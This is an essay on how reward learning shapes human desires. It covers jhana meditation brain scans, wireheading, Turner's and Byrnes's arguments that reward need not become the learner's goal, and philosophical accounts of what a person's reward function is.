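Buddhists describe eight jhanas, states that practiced meditators say they can enter at will by concentrating, usually on the breath. Meditators report strong physical pleasure in the first, joy in the second, contentment in the third and deep calm in the fourth. The last four are more abstract and have names such as "infinite space". Throughout, awareness of the outside world fades and inner speech nearly stops. If the reports are accurate, meditators can have intense pleasure without any of its usual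 innate triggers, and without surgery or drugs.

*Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* (Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues, 2013) reports the first recordings of brain activity during jhana. The only subject was a 53-year-old man with 17 years of training and about 6,000 hours of practice. The researchers knew of no one else in the United States who had the necessary training and was willing to take part. In the brain scanner, he spent about two minutes in each state and signaled each transition with finger taps and mouse clicks. The team skipped the first jhana because it made his head move, and the scanner's memory ran out after the fifth.

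Activity in the nucleus accumbens rose steeply in the second jhana, which the meditator compared to opening a birthday present and finding exactly what he most wanted. Part of the frontal cortex that tracks reported pleasure was also more active than at rest. Areas that handle sight, hearing and movement became less active, which Hagerty and his team take as evidence that he was not arousing himself by making small rhythmic movements or picturing a happy memory.

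They suggest that he may have set up a loop between the accumbens and the frontal cortex. Following each breath is a tiny task he can complete, and each success might bring a little reward, which holds his attention on the next breath. They did not test this idea.

The link between the joy and the reward system is looser than the headline result implies. Activity in the accumbens returned almost to its resting level in the third jhana, although meditators report that state as equally joyful, and fell below it in the fifth. Even in the second, the increase was moderate, while the man described the pleasure as extreme. The team's explanation is that a modest signal feels intense when the rest of the brain is quiet. The pleasure may instead come mostly from outside the accumbens. The scanner measured blood oxygen and could not separate the effects of dopamine from those of the brain's own opioids,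 which act in the same small region. Because the man went through the states only once each and always in the same order, a single distraction could also have changed the results. The team suspected that this happened in the fourth jhana.

A later study collected far more data, but again from one person. Massachusetts General Hospital (2023) describes a volunteer with more than 25 years of meditation experience, whom researchers scanned with a much stronger magnet during 27 sessions of jhana over five consecutive days. The volunteer rated the experience after each session, so the researchers could repeatedly compare brain activity with reported feelings. They called the work highly exploratory. In 2024 the same group knew of no other studies that had used this kind of brain scan on jhana, so the published evidence came from two meditators.

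### Why meditators stop meditating

Unlike Portenoy's patient with her electrode, jhana meditators are not known for neglecting everything else. Hagerty and colleagues write that meditators report the opposite of tolerance, because over time they reach the same state faster and with less effort. The researchers also know of no reports of withdrawal when people stop. Their own subject compared the first jhana to continuous multiple orgasms, but he meditated for just under an hour a day on average, which is fairly reassuring. That average is based on 6,000 hours over 17 years and includes retreats, which the team counted as eight hours of sitting per day.

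Skill is part of the explanation. B-19 had only to press a button, but a meditator must hold his attention steady for some time before feeling any pleasure. Hagerty's team point out that animals able to stimulate their own reward systems easily would have neglected food and mating and died out. If natural selection has worked against the ability, that would help explain why jhana takes so much training. But while difficulty explains why few people learn jhana, it is a weaker explanation of why those who have learned it ever stop.

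Credit assignment may matter more. A reward strengthens whatever came before it, which was pressing the button for B-19, includes buying the drug for a cocaine user, and is quiet attention to the breath for a meditator. Meditation teachers commonly warn that craving the pleasure of jhana keeps it from arriving. If they are right, each success strengthens a calm state of mind free of that craving.

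Meditation also differs from drug use in Redish's model of addiction, where a drug adds dopamine chemically and so keeps the learned value rising. Without a drug, once a practiced meditator fully expects the joy, the prediction error should fall to about zero and the value of meditating should level off. That level could be very high, however, so the model explains why the desire doesn't grow without limit but not why the meditator would stop to eat. Craving also depends heavily on cues, and jhana has few, though a meditation cushion may be one.

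The meditator might also get up because he wants breakfast, or because his daughter has to be at school by nine. Someone like Boris, who wants good feelings however they come about, would have little reason to stop meditating until his body forced him to. A meditator who can have bliss at will and still chooses to drive his daughter to school seems to want something other than bliss. This is better evidence than a neuroscientist's refusal of an implant, since the meditator has tried the pleasure many times and runs no surgical risk from having more. But he may also stop because he is tired or because the state fades. Hagerty's team thought that the low accumbens activity in the fifth jhana might reflect short-term tolerance.

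The reports also come from a select group. People who persist with meditation for decades tend to be patient, and many learn jhana within traditions that warn against attachment to pleasure. Beginners who found the practice disturbing, or let it take over their lives, are unlikely to volunteer for a brain scan. The setting also affects how others judge the behavior. A father who neglected his children to press a button all day would look like an addict, but one who left them for a monastery and spent his days in jhana might look devout. Asking families how many hours each meditator practices, and what they have stopped doing, would be a better check on compulsion than the meditators' own reports.

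## How learning from reward can produce goals other than reward

Reward may have helped the meditator become attached to his daughter without making him want reward itself. How a reward changes a person's desires depends on what the person was thinking and doing when the reward came.

### What a reward strengthens

Turner makes this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), using the example of someone eating pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in the brain. Credit assignment, the process that determines which thoughts or actions a reward signal strengthens, then makes whatever led to the bite more likely on similar evenings, including the thought that the pizza shop is nearby and the habit of reaching for a wallet after ordering. None of these thoughts or actions is about reward, so the diner becomes keener on pizza and friends but not on reward itself.

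Another diner might sit down thinking about how strongly the pizza will activate their reward circuitry. That thought also comes before the reward, so the reward strengthens it too, and over many meals this diner could become someone like Boris. Turner accepts that this can happen but sees no reason to expect it. He compares the diner to a learner that is rewarded for tidying a blue room and might, in principle, come to care about blue walls. The comparison is a little unfair because reward, unlike blue walls, is present every time a person learns from reward, so a desire for reward would fit all of a person's experience.

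In November 2022 Turner corrected the essay's claim that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. He conceded that this is not generally true of the algorithms he had in mind. The essay now describes reward as making certain actions more likely in certain situations. The pizza example still holds, because it requires only that the diner behaves differently on the next similar evening.

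Turner argues that a process that selects for high reward need not produce someone who pursues reward, since natural selection favored genetic fitness and produced people who use contraception. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for whatever reliably accompanies it. If a small child gets comfort only from her mother, wanting her mother and wanting comfort lead to the same amount of reward, so selection for reward alone cannot favor one over the other.

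Some learning algorithms provably arrive at the behavior that earns the most reward if they try every action often enough. If an extremely rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, such a learner would eventually travel there to take it. Turner points out that no real learner explores like this, because one that tried everything would soon die. People leave most actions untried, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

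By Turner's test, someone pursues reward if they reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. In a footnote, he guesses that most people who weren't very hungry would choose the pleasure without the pizza. He doesn't know how pleasure relates to the reward signal, but he concludes that people usually care about their own experience to some extent. Few parents, though, would choose the pleasure they get from their children over the children themselves.

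### A planner whose desires change

Turner's essay says little about planning, which people do all the time. Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a learner that plans. The planner predicts the consequences of its actions and chooses the plan it finds most desirable, but it starts with no desires. A second process, which Byrnes calls a "little demon", supplies them. This process compares the reward signal with how desirable the planner found the situation, and adjusts the planner's desires to reduce any difference.

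Suppose the planner gives a party 10 points of desire, but the party produces a reward of −5. The second process then makes whatever she is thinking about less desirable, which might be parties or loud music. The process does not understand parties, so it relies on simple rules, such as crediting or blaming the thought that is active now. In the notation used for the mouse, the planner's desires are the values V, and the second process adds αδ to them.

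Byrnes describes the whole system as maximizing reward, while the planner inside it pursues parties, friends and anything else it has come to desire. The planner cannot look up how much reward a new experience would produce, and finds out only through the experience itself. It also can't desire something it has no concept of, so a six-year-old who has never heard of a reward signal cannot want more of it. An adult who has read about reward signals can, but only if credit assignment has given the idea some value.

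Byrnes therefore distinguishes two desires that people often conflate. A weak wireheading drive is a desire for more reward, other things being equal, while a strong one is a desire for more reward and nothing else. Byrnes thinks almost everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one, although he is not certain that wanting to feel good is the same as wanting the reward signal. The surveys fit this view, since about half of participants said they would take a pill for pleasure but far fewer would give up their current lives for it.

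### When the signal itself becomes desirable

Whether a person comes to want the reward signal depends partly on timing. If credit goes mainly to what was on someone's mind just before the prediction error, the sight and smell of the pizza are more likely to receive it than the reward signal, which arrives with the error. But people also anticipate pleasure. The thought "this will be delicious" just before a bite can also receive credit, so timing probably weakens the desire for pleasure without preventing it.

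Credit assignment also has built-in biases. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before an electric shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they struggle to connect the sound with vomiting or the taste with the shock. Byrnes suggests that the brain may similarly favor simple sensations, such as sweetness, over abstract ideas, such as the activity of one's own neurons. He says he is still confused about how this works.

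The remaining influence is what the person learned first. Byrnes calls it "Finders Keepers" and relates it to blocking, the failure to learn about a redundant cue. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* traces blocking to the fact that all the cues present share a single prediction. When nothing of value follows the reward, the error is

δ = r − (V₁ + V₂ + …)

where the sum covers every cue or idea the learner has in mind. Each of them can gain value only if the reward exceeds what they jointly predict.

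### Candy and the electrode

Suppose a girl named Nina learns that candy brings a reward of 1. At 15 she hears in a biology class that candy works by causing a signal in her brain, and she thinks about the signal while eating candy. The candy already predicts the whole reward, so the prediction error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, and the idea of the signal gains no value even though it is accurate.

At 40, Nina receives a button-controlled electrode to treat chronic pain. One afternoon she presses the button while eating candy, and the reward rises to 5. The expected reward was 1, so the error is 4. The table uses a learning rate of 0.5 and rests on two assumptions: candy's value stays at 1, because she eats plenty of it without the electrode, and she is thinking about the button, not the signal.

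| What Nina does | Predicted reward | Actual reward | Error | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats her first candy | 0 | 1 | 1 | Candy rises to 0.5 |
| Eats candy after years of it | 1 | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Eats candy while thinking of the signal | 1 | 1 | 0 | Nothing; the signal stays at 0 |
| Presses the button for the first time | 1 | 5 | 4 | The button rises to 2 |
| Presses it a second time | 3 | 5 | 2 | The button rises to 3 |
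| Presses it a third time | 4 | 5 | 1 | The button rises to 3.5 |
| Presses it after many times | 5 | 5 | 0 | Nothing; the button stays at 4 |

Suppose an evening with her children is worth 3 to Nina. Before the operation, she would have preferred the evening even if a neurologist had told her exactly how much reward the button would produce, because the button was worth 0 to her. After the third press, she prefers the button. Her desires have changed, although she has learned no new fact about the electrode. The same learning rule can therefore produce both the healthy person who refuses a pleasure machine and the patient who neglects her family to keep pressing.

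Byrnes uses himself as an example of someone who has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but imagining it leaves him more or less indifferent. Reading papers about how cocaine acts on the brain has not made him want it, but taking it might.

But a starting value of exactly 0 is too low for most people. Nina has enjoyed many things by age 40, so the idea of something wonderful already has some value for her, and a good description of the electrode would give the electrode some of that value. People often try a drug because friends have told them how good it feels. A more realistic Nina would be mildly tempted beforehand, as someone with a weak wireheading drive would be, and would refuse because the surgery and the lost evenings matter more to her.

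She ends up wanting the button, which is an object in the world, like the tablets that some Parkinson's patients hoard. If she had been thinking about the signal as she pressed the button, that idea would have received some of the credit, and she would have begun to want the signal too.

### Evidence for the example

Recordings from dopamine neurons support the first half of Nina's story. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that the neurons do not react when no reward follows a blocked cue, because the animal never learned to expect one. When a reward does follow, they respond as they would to an unexpected reward. People show blocking too. In *The neurobiology of schizotypy*, healthy volunteers learned which cues predicted an allergic reaction. They were less likely to predict an allergy from a blocked cue, and less confident when they did.

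Blocking does not always occur, though. *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* mentions researchers who had difficulty reproducing it in rats, and some volunteers in the allergy study learned about the blocked cue anyway. These experiments also used simple cues, so the idea that a childhood of eating candy can block an abstract idea about the brain is a guess by analogy.

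In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation*, Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) stimulated rats' dopamine neurons either 20 times a second, which resembles a natural prediction error, or 50 times a second, which is faster than these neurons normally fire. The six rats that could earn the slower stimulation pressed a lever for it when every press delivered it. They largely gave up when it took an average of five or ten presses, although they kept working that hard for sugar pellets. The five rats that could earn the faster stimulation kept pressing for it.

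The slower stimulation still caused learning. In nine other rats, it led them to learn about a sound that they would otherwise have ignored because of blocking. So a signal of natural strength changed what rats learned without becoming something they would work hard for, while an unnaturally strong one did become a goal. We would expect this if reward signals normally shape desires without being desired. However, the groups were small, and the match with Nina's electrode is inexact because stimulating dopamine neurons imitates the prediction error more closely than it imitates the reward itself.

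In Redish's model of addiction, the button's value would never level off at 4, because the stimulation would force a new error at every press. Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, tested a consequence of that idea by playing rats one tone that predicted sugar and another that predicted an opioid. If the opioid tone's value had kept growing, the dopamine neurons should have responded more to it, but the same neurons responded about equally to both tones. The result also counts against Nina's table, because the rats worked harder for the opioid than for the sugar, and any model where dopamine reflects learned value would therefore predict a larger response to the opioid tone.

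### Values that protect themselves

Pope and Turner think of a person's values as influences on their decisions. Past rewards have built up these influences, and each is active in particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by CHAI, a research center where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile is rewarding, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet or to tell a joke. This builds an influence that draws the person toward the friend whenever the friend is nearby.

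If someone then found a far more rewarding activity, such as pressing Nina's button, learning would strengthen that activity at the expense of the old values. Pope argues that this is why people dread wireheading. A father who understands what the button would do to him can foresee neglecting his daughter. He cares about her now, so he stays away from the button. Turner explains people's reluctance in the same way, using the example of someone who cares about dogs and doesn't want to stop caring about them.

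People protect some of their desires much more than others. Byrnes would not mind if he stopped preferring chocolate ice cream to strawberry, but he would mind very much if his brainstem gradually made him stop loving his children.

Pope also makes the bolder claim that most of the circuits behind human values have something like an instinct for self-preservation, and that early values limit which later ones a person can adopt. He infers this from the fact that the brain slowly prunes circuits it doesn't use, so a circuit that leads a person to keep using it will tend to last longer. For example, someone who grew up believing that stealing is wrong may meet utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness, and notice that it could justify robbing a bank. They might reject it, apply it only to questions such as where to donate, or adopt a version with a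 rule against theft. Pope thinks this competition among values helps explain why they change less easily with age.

The bolder claim goes well beyond the evidence. Pruning could preserve useful habits without any circuit resisting change, and Pope called his account a simplification when other participants asked how much planning such circuits could do. Ordinary foresight is enough to explain the father's refusal, but people do not always foresee the danger. Portenoy's patient accepted her electrode as a treatment for pain, so her love for her family gave her no reason to refuse it, and by the time she might have seen the danger she already wanted to stimulate herself.

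### Gwern's objection

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that Turner's reasoning covers only a narrow class of learners. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust behavior directly in response to rewards and have no built-in ability to predict the consequences of actions. People do predict consequences. If someone tells you the cheese is now on a different shelf, you go straight to that shelf without first having to find the old one empty.

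Gwern doubts that the argument holds even within the narrow class. Suppose a simple program must choose between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. It learns to choose left, and when the reward moves to the right lever, it keeps choosing left until further training slowly changes its habit. A second program gets the same training but can also see a record of its recent rewards. After perhaps five failures, it switches levers without further training. Evolution cannot plan but produced people who can, and similarly, a training method that did no planning produced a program that follows the reward when it moves.

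Turner replied that a system which searches directly for the highest reward does pursue reward, and that he should have stated the essay's scope at the start. But he maintained that its lesson applies more widely. When AlphaZero looks ahead in a game, it relies on a learned estimate of how good each position is, so it may be pursuing something that merely accompanied reward in the past. Gwern answered that the estimate is only a shortcut, and that deeper search corrects its mistakes. Such programs will give up pieces or territory to make a win more certain, because only winning earns reward.

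Gwern's argument is stronger for chess. The program has the rules, including which final positions count as wins, so it can check its estimates against actual outcomes. Nina has no comparable check. She can imagine pressing the button in great detail, but how attractive the imagined press seems depends on a value she learned from other experiences. The same is true of Byrnes's planner, who plans as well as Gwern's argument requires but still judges her plans by her present desires. Planning leads a person to pursue reward only if the brain scores plans by the reward they would actually produce.

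Learned values become more accurate with experience, so people's desires should come to match reward fairly well for things they do often, such as eating lunch or seeing friends. Desires need not match reward for things people avoid. Correcting every error in the learned values would require trying every addictive drug many times, and someone who foresees the result can choose never to take any.

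Another participant in the debate, who has done research on dopamine, thinks people do aim for reward but are bad at it. In this view, they judge an option by imagining a few vivid outcomes and roughly averaging how they feel, so the painful thought of an abandoned family outweighs decades of pleasure in Nozick's experience machine. If so, better reasoners should be more willing to enter. Philosophers refuse about as often as students do, which is slight evidence against this view. But training in philosophy may not make people better at predicting reward.

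Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments as it applies to language models. He had reasoned that a learner cannot come to want reward early on because it does not yet have the concept, but language models have read about reward before their training by reward begins. He thinks the argument still seems to apply to people, who come to value friends and hobbies long before they hear that the brain has a reward system. It does apply to wanting a signal in the brain, but it gives much less reason to think that people won't come to want pleasure, because even toddlers know what it is to feel good.

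### Whether evolution did the work instead

People's attachment to real things may have come from evolution rather than from anything a person learns. A reader suggested this to Byrnes while discussing a learner that gets a reward whenever someone presses a certain button. A very simple learner would be happy watching videos of the button. A cleverer one would want the real button pressed, and an even cleverer one would notice the wire behind the button and want to use that. The reader thought it would take delicate tuning for learning to stop at the real button, so if people stop there, evolution must have made them do so in advance.

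Byrnes answered that learning can do this without delicate tuning. A video of the button brings no reward, so the learner soon loses interest in it, much as a depressed woman might put on the jazz she used to love, feel nothing and turn it off. Knowing that the wire exists doesn't make the learner want it. The learner would have to try it first, and a learner that already loves the button has a reason not to.

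This reply is convincing about videos but explains less about Nozick's machine, where simulated friends would be just as rewarding as real ones. Learning can account for Anna's refusal only if it attached her to her friends themselves. That is plausible, because a child makes sense of the world by keeping track of particular people who still exist when they leave the room. But nobody has shown that this is enough to make an adult turn down a perfect copy.

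Another critic doubted that learning from reward could explain how strongly people fear death or care about their children's success, and saw no reason for evolution to have relied on reward alone. Byrnes agrees that some behavior, such as vomiting, needs no learning, but he thinks evolution often works through reward. For example, people have an innate fear of heights because falls can kill, and each person learns from that fear to be careful on ladders and balconies, which their ancestors never saw.

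The disagreement is about how specific the innate part can be. If the cortex starts out blank, the genome cannot refer to Anna's friends, or to the difference between a real friend and a simulated one. But if the cortex has useful content from the start, as the critics listed in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* think, people could be born with some readiness to care about what is real. Part of Anna's loyalty would then be inherited, but she would still want her friends and not the reward signal they trigger.

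## Whether a person has one reward function to be aligned with

In Nina's table, candy was worth 1 and the electrode 5, and nothing she decided could change those numbers. Engineers can fix such numbers for an AI system because they write its reward function, but nobody writes one for a person. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox in *Where does value come from?*. A program learning to play a video game receives points through a dedicated channel, but a person receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and the brain has to work out how good they are.

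If a person's own goals help to set those values, it becomes unclear how the goals could depart from the reward function. For example, Ruth, a retired nurse, practices the cello alone for two hours every morning, though she isn't very good and has no plans to perform. Whether she is following her reward function depends on what that function is.

### Reward as a set of innate triggers

The simplest answer is that reward comes from innate triggers, such as food, sex, injury and some kinds of company. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, calls this view nativism and finds it implicit in much of neuroscience. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, similarly defines a reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as having value for the purpose of learning. He excludes ice cream, books and particular friendships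 because people have to learn to value them.

Under nativism, Ruth is misaligned if she wants to play the cello for its own sake but playing brings her little innate reward. It would be hard to establish that the reward is small, since she may be satisfying her curiosity or imagining her old teacher's approval.

Researchers also disagree about what the triggers are. *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* (2025) argues that the primary reward of food is an internal signal about energy and nutrients that comes after swallowing. Sweetness would then be only an early sign of this reward. The theory does not easily explain why the rats preferred saccharin to cocaine, because saccharin supplies no energy. However, sweetness might keep its appeal for some time before an animal learns that no energy follows.

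De Font-Reaulx's main objection to nativism is that it implies people value science and love only as means of setting off their innate triggers. This follows only if people are trying to get whatever trains them. On Turner's and Byrnes's accounts of learning, reward can lead Ruth to value the cello for its own sake.

Chandra Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, describes another way for a nativist to allow for learned attachments. In his example, the innate basis of a fan's attachment to the Detroit Lions football team is his enjoyment of athletic displays and of his father's and friends' company. Over time the team itself becomes a source of reward signals. Anna's circuitry could come to reward her particular friends in the same way, although her genome could not have specified them. But if almost anything a person loves can become a source of reward,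 very few loves will count as misaligned.

### The older dispute about pleasure

The complaint about reduction is much older than neuroscience. Psychological hedonism is the theory that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and freedom from pain. On this view, even a monk who gets up at 3 a.m. to pray wants a good feeling. The English clergyman Joseph Butler attacked the theory in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He argued that eating pleases people because they have an appetite for food. Someone who wanted only pleasure would have no such appetites to satisfy, and so would get no pleasure. Butler concluded that the desire for food must come before the pleasure and be for the food itself. His conclusion is about what people desire, so it could hold even if past rewards created those desires.

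The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson replied in *Unto Others* (1998) that wanting something before enjoying it is compatible with hedonism. A woman might want food only because she wants pleasure and believes food will provide it. She would still want the food first and enjoy it afterwards. Butler's premise is also doubtful for innate triggers of pleasure, since a newborn seems to enjoy its first taste of sugar without having wanted any.

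Sober and Wilson nevertheless thought hedonism was probably false, because a purely hedonistic parent would be less reliable at protecting a child. Suppose a toddler is walking toward a pond, and each step in the parent's mind works 95% of the time. A parent who wants the child to be safe only has to notice the danger, so they act 95% of the time. A hedonistic parent has to notice the danger, feel distress, and believe that a rescue will end the distress, so they act 0.95³, or about 86%, of the time. Natural selection should favor the parent who cares directly about the child. The numbers are invented, though, and if the distress and the belief were almost automatic, the hedonistic parent would do nearly as well.

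### Reward as progress toward a goal

Juechems and Summerfield think reward depends on a person's goals. They begin with hunger and thirst. The body has a desired level, or setpoint, for each of its needs, and a drink is rewarding because it brings the body closer to that level:

reward = distance from the setpoints before − distance afterwards

Suppose a hiker is 3 units short of water and 1 unit short of food. In the simplest version of the model, her distance from the setpoints is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16.

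| What the hiker has had | Remaining distance | Reward for the latest item |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.16 | |
| 1 unit of food | 3.00 | 0.16 |
| 1 unit of water instead | 2.24 | 0.93 |
| 3 units of water | 1.00 | 0.41 for the third |
| 4 units of water | 1.41 | −0.41 for the fourth |

The first drink has a value of 0.93 and the fourth has a negative value, although the water is the same. A nativist can accept this, because the body's setpoints are innate. Juechems and Summerfield propose that people also learn new setpoints, for things such as financial stability, moral worth or professional status, and that moving closer to them is rewarding too.

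Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, define reward as a signal of how well someone is doing at their current goal. They imagine two skiers on the same slope, one looking for a friend and the other racing. Reaching the friend rewards only the first skier, and a fast time rewards only the second. They also cite evidence that runners' satisfaction after a marathon depends on the target time they had set themselves.

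By this definition, Ruth is rewarded whenever she plays a passage better than she did the day before. She would be misaligned on a morning when she watched television instead, unless watching television had become her goal. If the reward function changes whenever the goal does, a person can rarely be misaligned with it.

De Font-Reaulx raises a different problem, about where the goals come from. If Ruth learned to want to play the cello, something must have counted as success while she was learning to want it. If only a goal can set that standard, she needed an earlier goal, and another before that one. Sripada argues more generally that a learner needs a standard of success and cannot learn that standard by the same process. Adding a higher-order reward function that chooses among lower ones does not solve the problem, because something still has to determine the higher one.

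Molinaro and Collins admit that their theory is circular but think the circularity may be real. Reaching a goal produces reward, which makes the person more likely to choose that goal again, and this could help explain habits, lasting interests and compulsive drug use. They also suggest several sources of new goals. A student may choose medicine because the salary will buy comforts that satisfy innate needs, because a parent is a doctor, or because she notices herself getting better at biology. *Subjective functions* (2025) proposes a single rule that generates goals from the prediction error they are expected to produce, but it is not yet known whether the rule predicts the goals people actually choose.

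Each of these suggestions ends the regress with something the person did not learn, such as innate needs, a readiness to copy others or an interest in progress. The goal view therefore still seems to need an innate reward function, though a more abstract one than a list of foods and injuries.

### Rewards created by an instruction

If goals determine reward, something that has never come with food, money or praise should become rewarding as soon as someone adopts it as a goal. *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (McDougle et al., 2022) tested this in a brain scanner. Participants learned by trial and error which responses were correct. Sometimes a correct response earned points, and sometimes it produced an abstract pattern that the researchers had just told them was the goal. The patterns worked as a substitute for reward, and brain regions rich in dopamine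 responded to them much as they did to points. This brain response was more reliable when the prefrontal cortex had been more active while the person was taking in the goal.

In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, Molinaro and Collins repeated the behavioral part of the experiment with two groups of students. The students had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures, so guessing would be right a third of the time. In the first group, the goal pattern changed on every trial.

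| Group | Correct when learning from points | Correct when learning from goal patterns |
|---|---|---|
| New patterns on every trial (90 people) | 79% | 65% |
| Same patterns throughout (93 people) | 79% | 76% |

Students in both groups learned worse from goal patterns than from points, but the gap was much smaller when they did not have to memorize a new pattern each time. Forgetting which pattern was the goal explains little of the difference, because the students rarely made mistakes when they had to press a key to "collect" each goal pattern. Both groups reported that points felt more rewarding than goal patterns, so a weaker feeling of reward may account for some of the remaining gap.

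One sentence from an experimenter can evidently change what a person's reward circuitry responds to. The newer paper *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* therefore treats goal-dependent outcomes as a third class of reward, separate from innate triggers and from things like money that people have learned to associate with them. But the goal pattern signaled that students were right, and most students have been praised for being right since they were small, so the pattern's value may have come from that history. In McDougle's study, the prediction errors for goal patterns were also not statistically significant in one part of the striatum, although a whole-brain comparison found no difference between patterns and points.

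Another experiment set people's goal against the reward. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) showed people sets of four products they had already rated. In some rounds people picked the product they liked most, and in others the one they liked least. When the whole set was attractive, they were faster to pick the best product but slower to pick the worst. The same reversal appeared in a follow-up where participants received one of the products.

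In the scanner, activity in the ventral striatum and part of the frontal cortex rose when the chosen product fitted the instruction much better than the others, even when it was the least liked. Many earlier researchers had interpreted such activity as a measure of reward, because they had only asked people to choose the best option. But the same regions were also more active for attractive sets of products, whatever the instruction, and people said they liked those sets more. The brain seems to register both how good the options are and how well they serve the current task. Frömer and colleagues add that a choice that clearly fits the goal is also easy and makes people feel confident, and that this pleasant feeling could explain some of the activity.

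These results make it unlikely that a person's reward function is entirely separate from their goals. They don't show that goals replace the innate triggers. The goals studied lasted seconds or minutes, and nobody has shown that Ruth's ambition to play the cello, which has lasted for years, works the same way.

### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx thinks nativism and the goal view both wrongly treat reward as two things at once, a simple signal that trains the brain and what a person is ultimately trying to get. He proposes that the signal only trains the brain, and that the mind is trying to get a quantity he calls basic value. On his account, the mind cannot observe basic value directly, but reward signals are evidence of how much of it something has.

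He draws an analogy with vision. Light from a tree produces a signal in the retina, and the brain uses the signal to estimate how far away the tree is. The estimate is about the tree, not the retina. Similarly, the pleasure of a friend's visit could be evidence that the visit is worth having.

The learning rule from the cheese example still works with this interpretation. Under standard assumptions, the learned values settle at the basic values if reward signals are noisy but correct on average, but not if the signals are consistently wrong. Suppose a doughnut has a basic value of 1, but its sugar produces signals that average 3. The office worker's estimate will settle near 3, and eating more doughnuts won't correct it, since their signals will also be too high on average. De Font-Reaulx thinks people can also revise these estimates by reasoning, so reading that the doughnut contains 600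 calories might lower the estimate.

A person is misaligned, then, when their learned values differ from basic value. Ruth is misaligned if she overestimates the value of playing the cello. Wireheading amounts to creating false evidence, and de Font-Reaulx argues that a rational person would discount it, as people discount an optical illusion once they know how it works.

The obvious difficulty is saying what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as a quantity that increases motivation in proportion to its size. His example is Kurt, who tries to maximize holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy. De Font-Reaulx treats whether anything makes Kurt's estimates accurate as a further question.

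That answer explains Kurt's behavior but weakens the account of misalignment. If nothing in the world determines how holy a pilgrimage is, Kurt cannot overestimate it. Similarly, calling Nina's electrode misleading assumes that pressing the button has little basic value, which the theory gives no way to check. Portenoy's patient is also a problem for the account, because she knew that a device was causing her sensations and kept pressing anyway, whereas someone who understands an optical illusion usually stops acting on it. De Font-Reaulx could reply that she was not being rational, or that the signals trained her faster than reasoning could correct them. The second reply is plausible, but it implies that knowing the source of a signal may offer little protection against it.

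### Desire as whatever the brain treats as reward

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder argues that wanting something for its own sake consists in the brain's treating it as a reward. On this view, if a father wants his daughter to be healthy, then thinking or perceiving that she is healthy contributes to the signal that drives his reward learning. Desires also usually move people to act and bring pleasure when they come true, but Schroeder regards these as effects of desire, not as what desire is.

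On this view, the daughter's health can itself be the reward, so the father's love isn't reduced to a wish for food or comfort. The view also implies that he wants her to be healthy and does not want the reward signal, which is part of what makes his state a desire.

If wanting something for its own sake is the same thing as the reward system treating it as a reward, just as water is H₂O, then what people ultimately want cannot be misaligned with their reward system. Cases involving electrodes, drugs or hunger strikes could not count as evidence of misalignment. Whether Ruth wants to play the cello for its own sake or only as a means to something else would depend entirely on whether her brain treats playing as a reward, regardless of what she says.

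Schroeder's theory may still be true, since a good scientific identification often makes a question disappear. Other conflicts would remain, because a smoker can act out of habit against his strongest desire, and Clara can judge that a promise matters more than she wants it to. The theory would face a serious objection if researchers found someone who worked for a cause for decades, and plainly cared about it for its own sake, but whose reward system never responded to its success. Most people would say that this person wanted the cause to succeed and that Schroeder's definition was wrong.

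### Several learners and a movable boundary

Butlin considered human reward functions because AI systems might use them to learn what people value. One of his concerns is that a person may have more than one. Researchers widely accept that the brain learns values through several systems. Haas's *Reinforcement learning* distinguishes reflex-like responses to cues, habits, and planning toward a goal. If these systems use different reward functions, the office worker could be aligned with one and misaligned with another. For instance, the habit of walking to the kitchen might depend on signals from the gut, while the plan to go there might depend on how doughnuts taste.

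But several systems could share one reward function. A rat that presses a lever out of habit for cheese it now dislikes may have only one. Its habit would reflect the old rewards, and its planning would reflect the new disgust. To show that the systems have different reward functions, researchers would need to find that they respond differently to the same new experience. Butlin presents the possibility of different reward functions as a reason for pessimism, but so far it is only a possibility. He also allows that people may have no reward function at all if, as Juechems and Summerfield suspect, reward learning is a poor model of how people choose.

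Some of what a person values may not be in any reward function. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in an observant Jewish home and later became an atheist. She no longer cares about the dietary laws, but when she plans dinner she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or mild?", so she ends up eating differently. Aronowitz argues that Masha still values parts of her old life, because they shape how she divides up her options. A complete list of what she finds rewarding would leave out this influence.

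Butlin's other doubt concerns where the person ends and the environment begins. In the standard theory, reward reaches the learner from its environment. Haas points out that researchers often count parts of the body as environment, although the skin is a natural place to draw the boundary. The computer scientist Andrew Barto, one of the founders of the theory, draws it inside the skull, because other parts of the brain generate the reward signal. The learner is then only the part that receives the signal, rather than the whole person.

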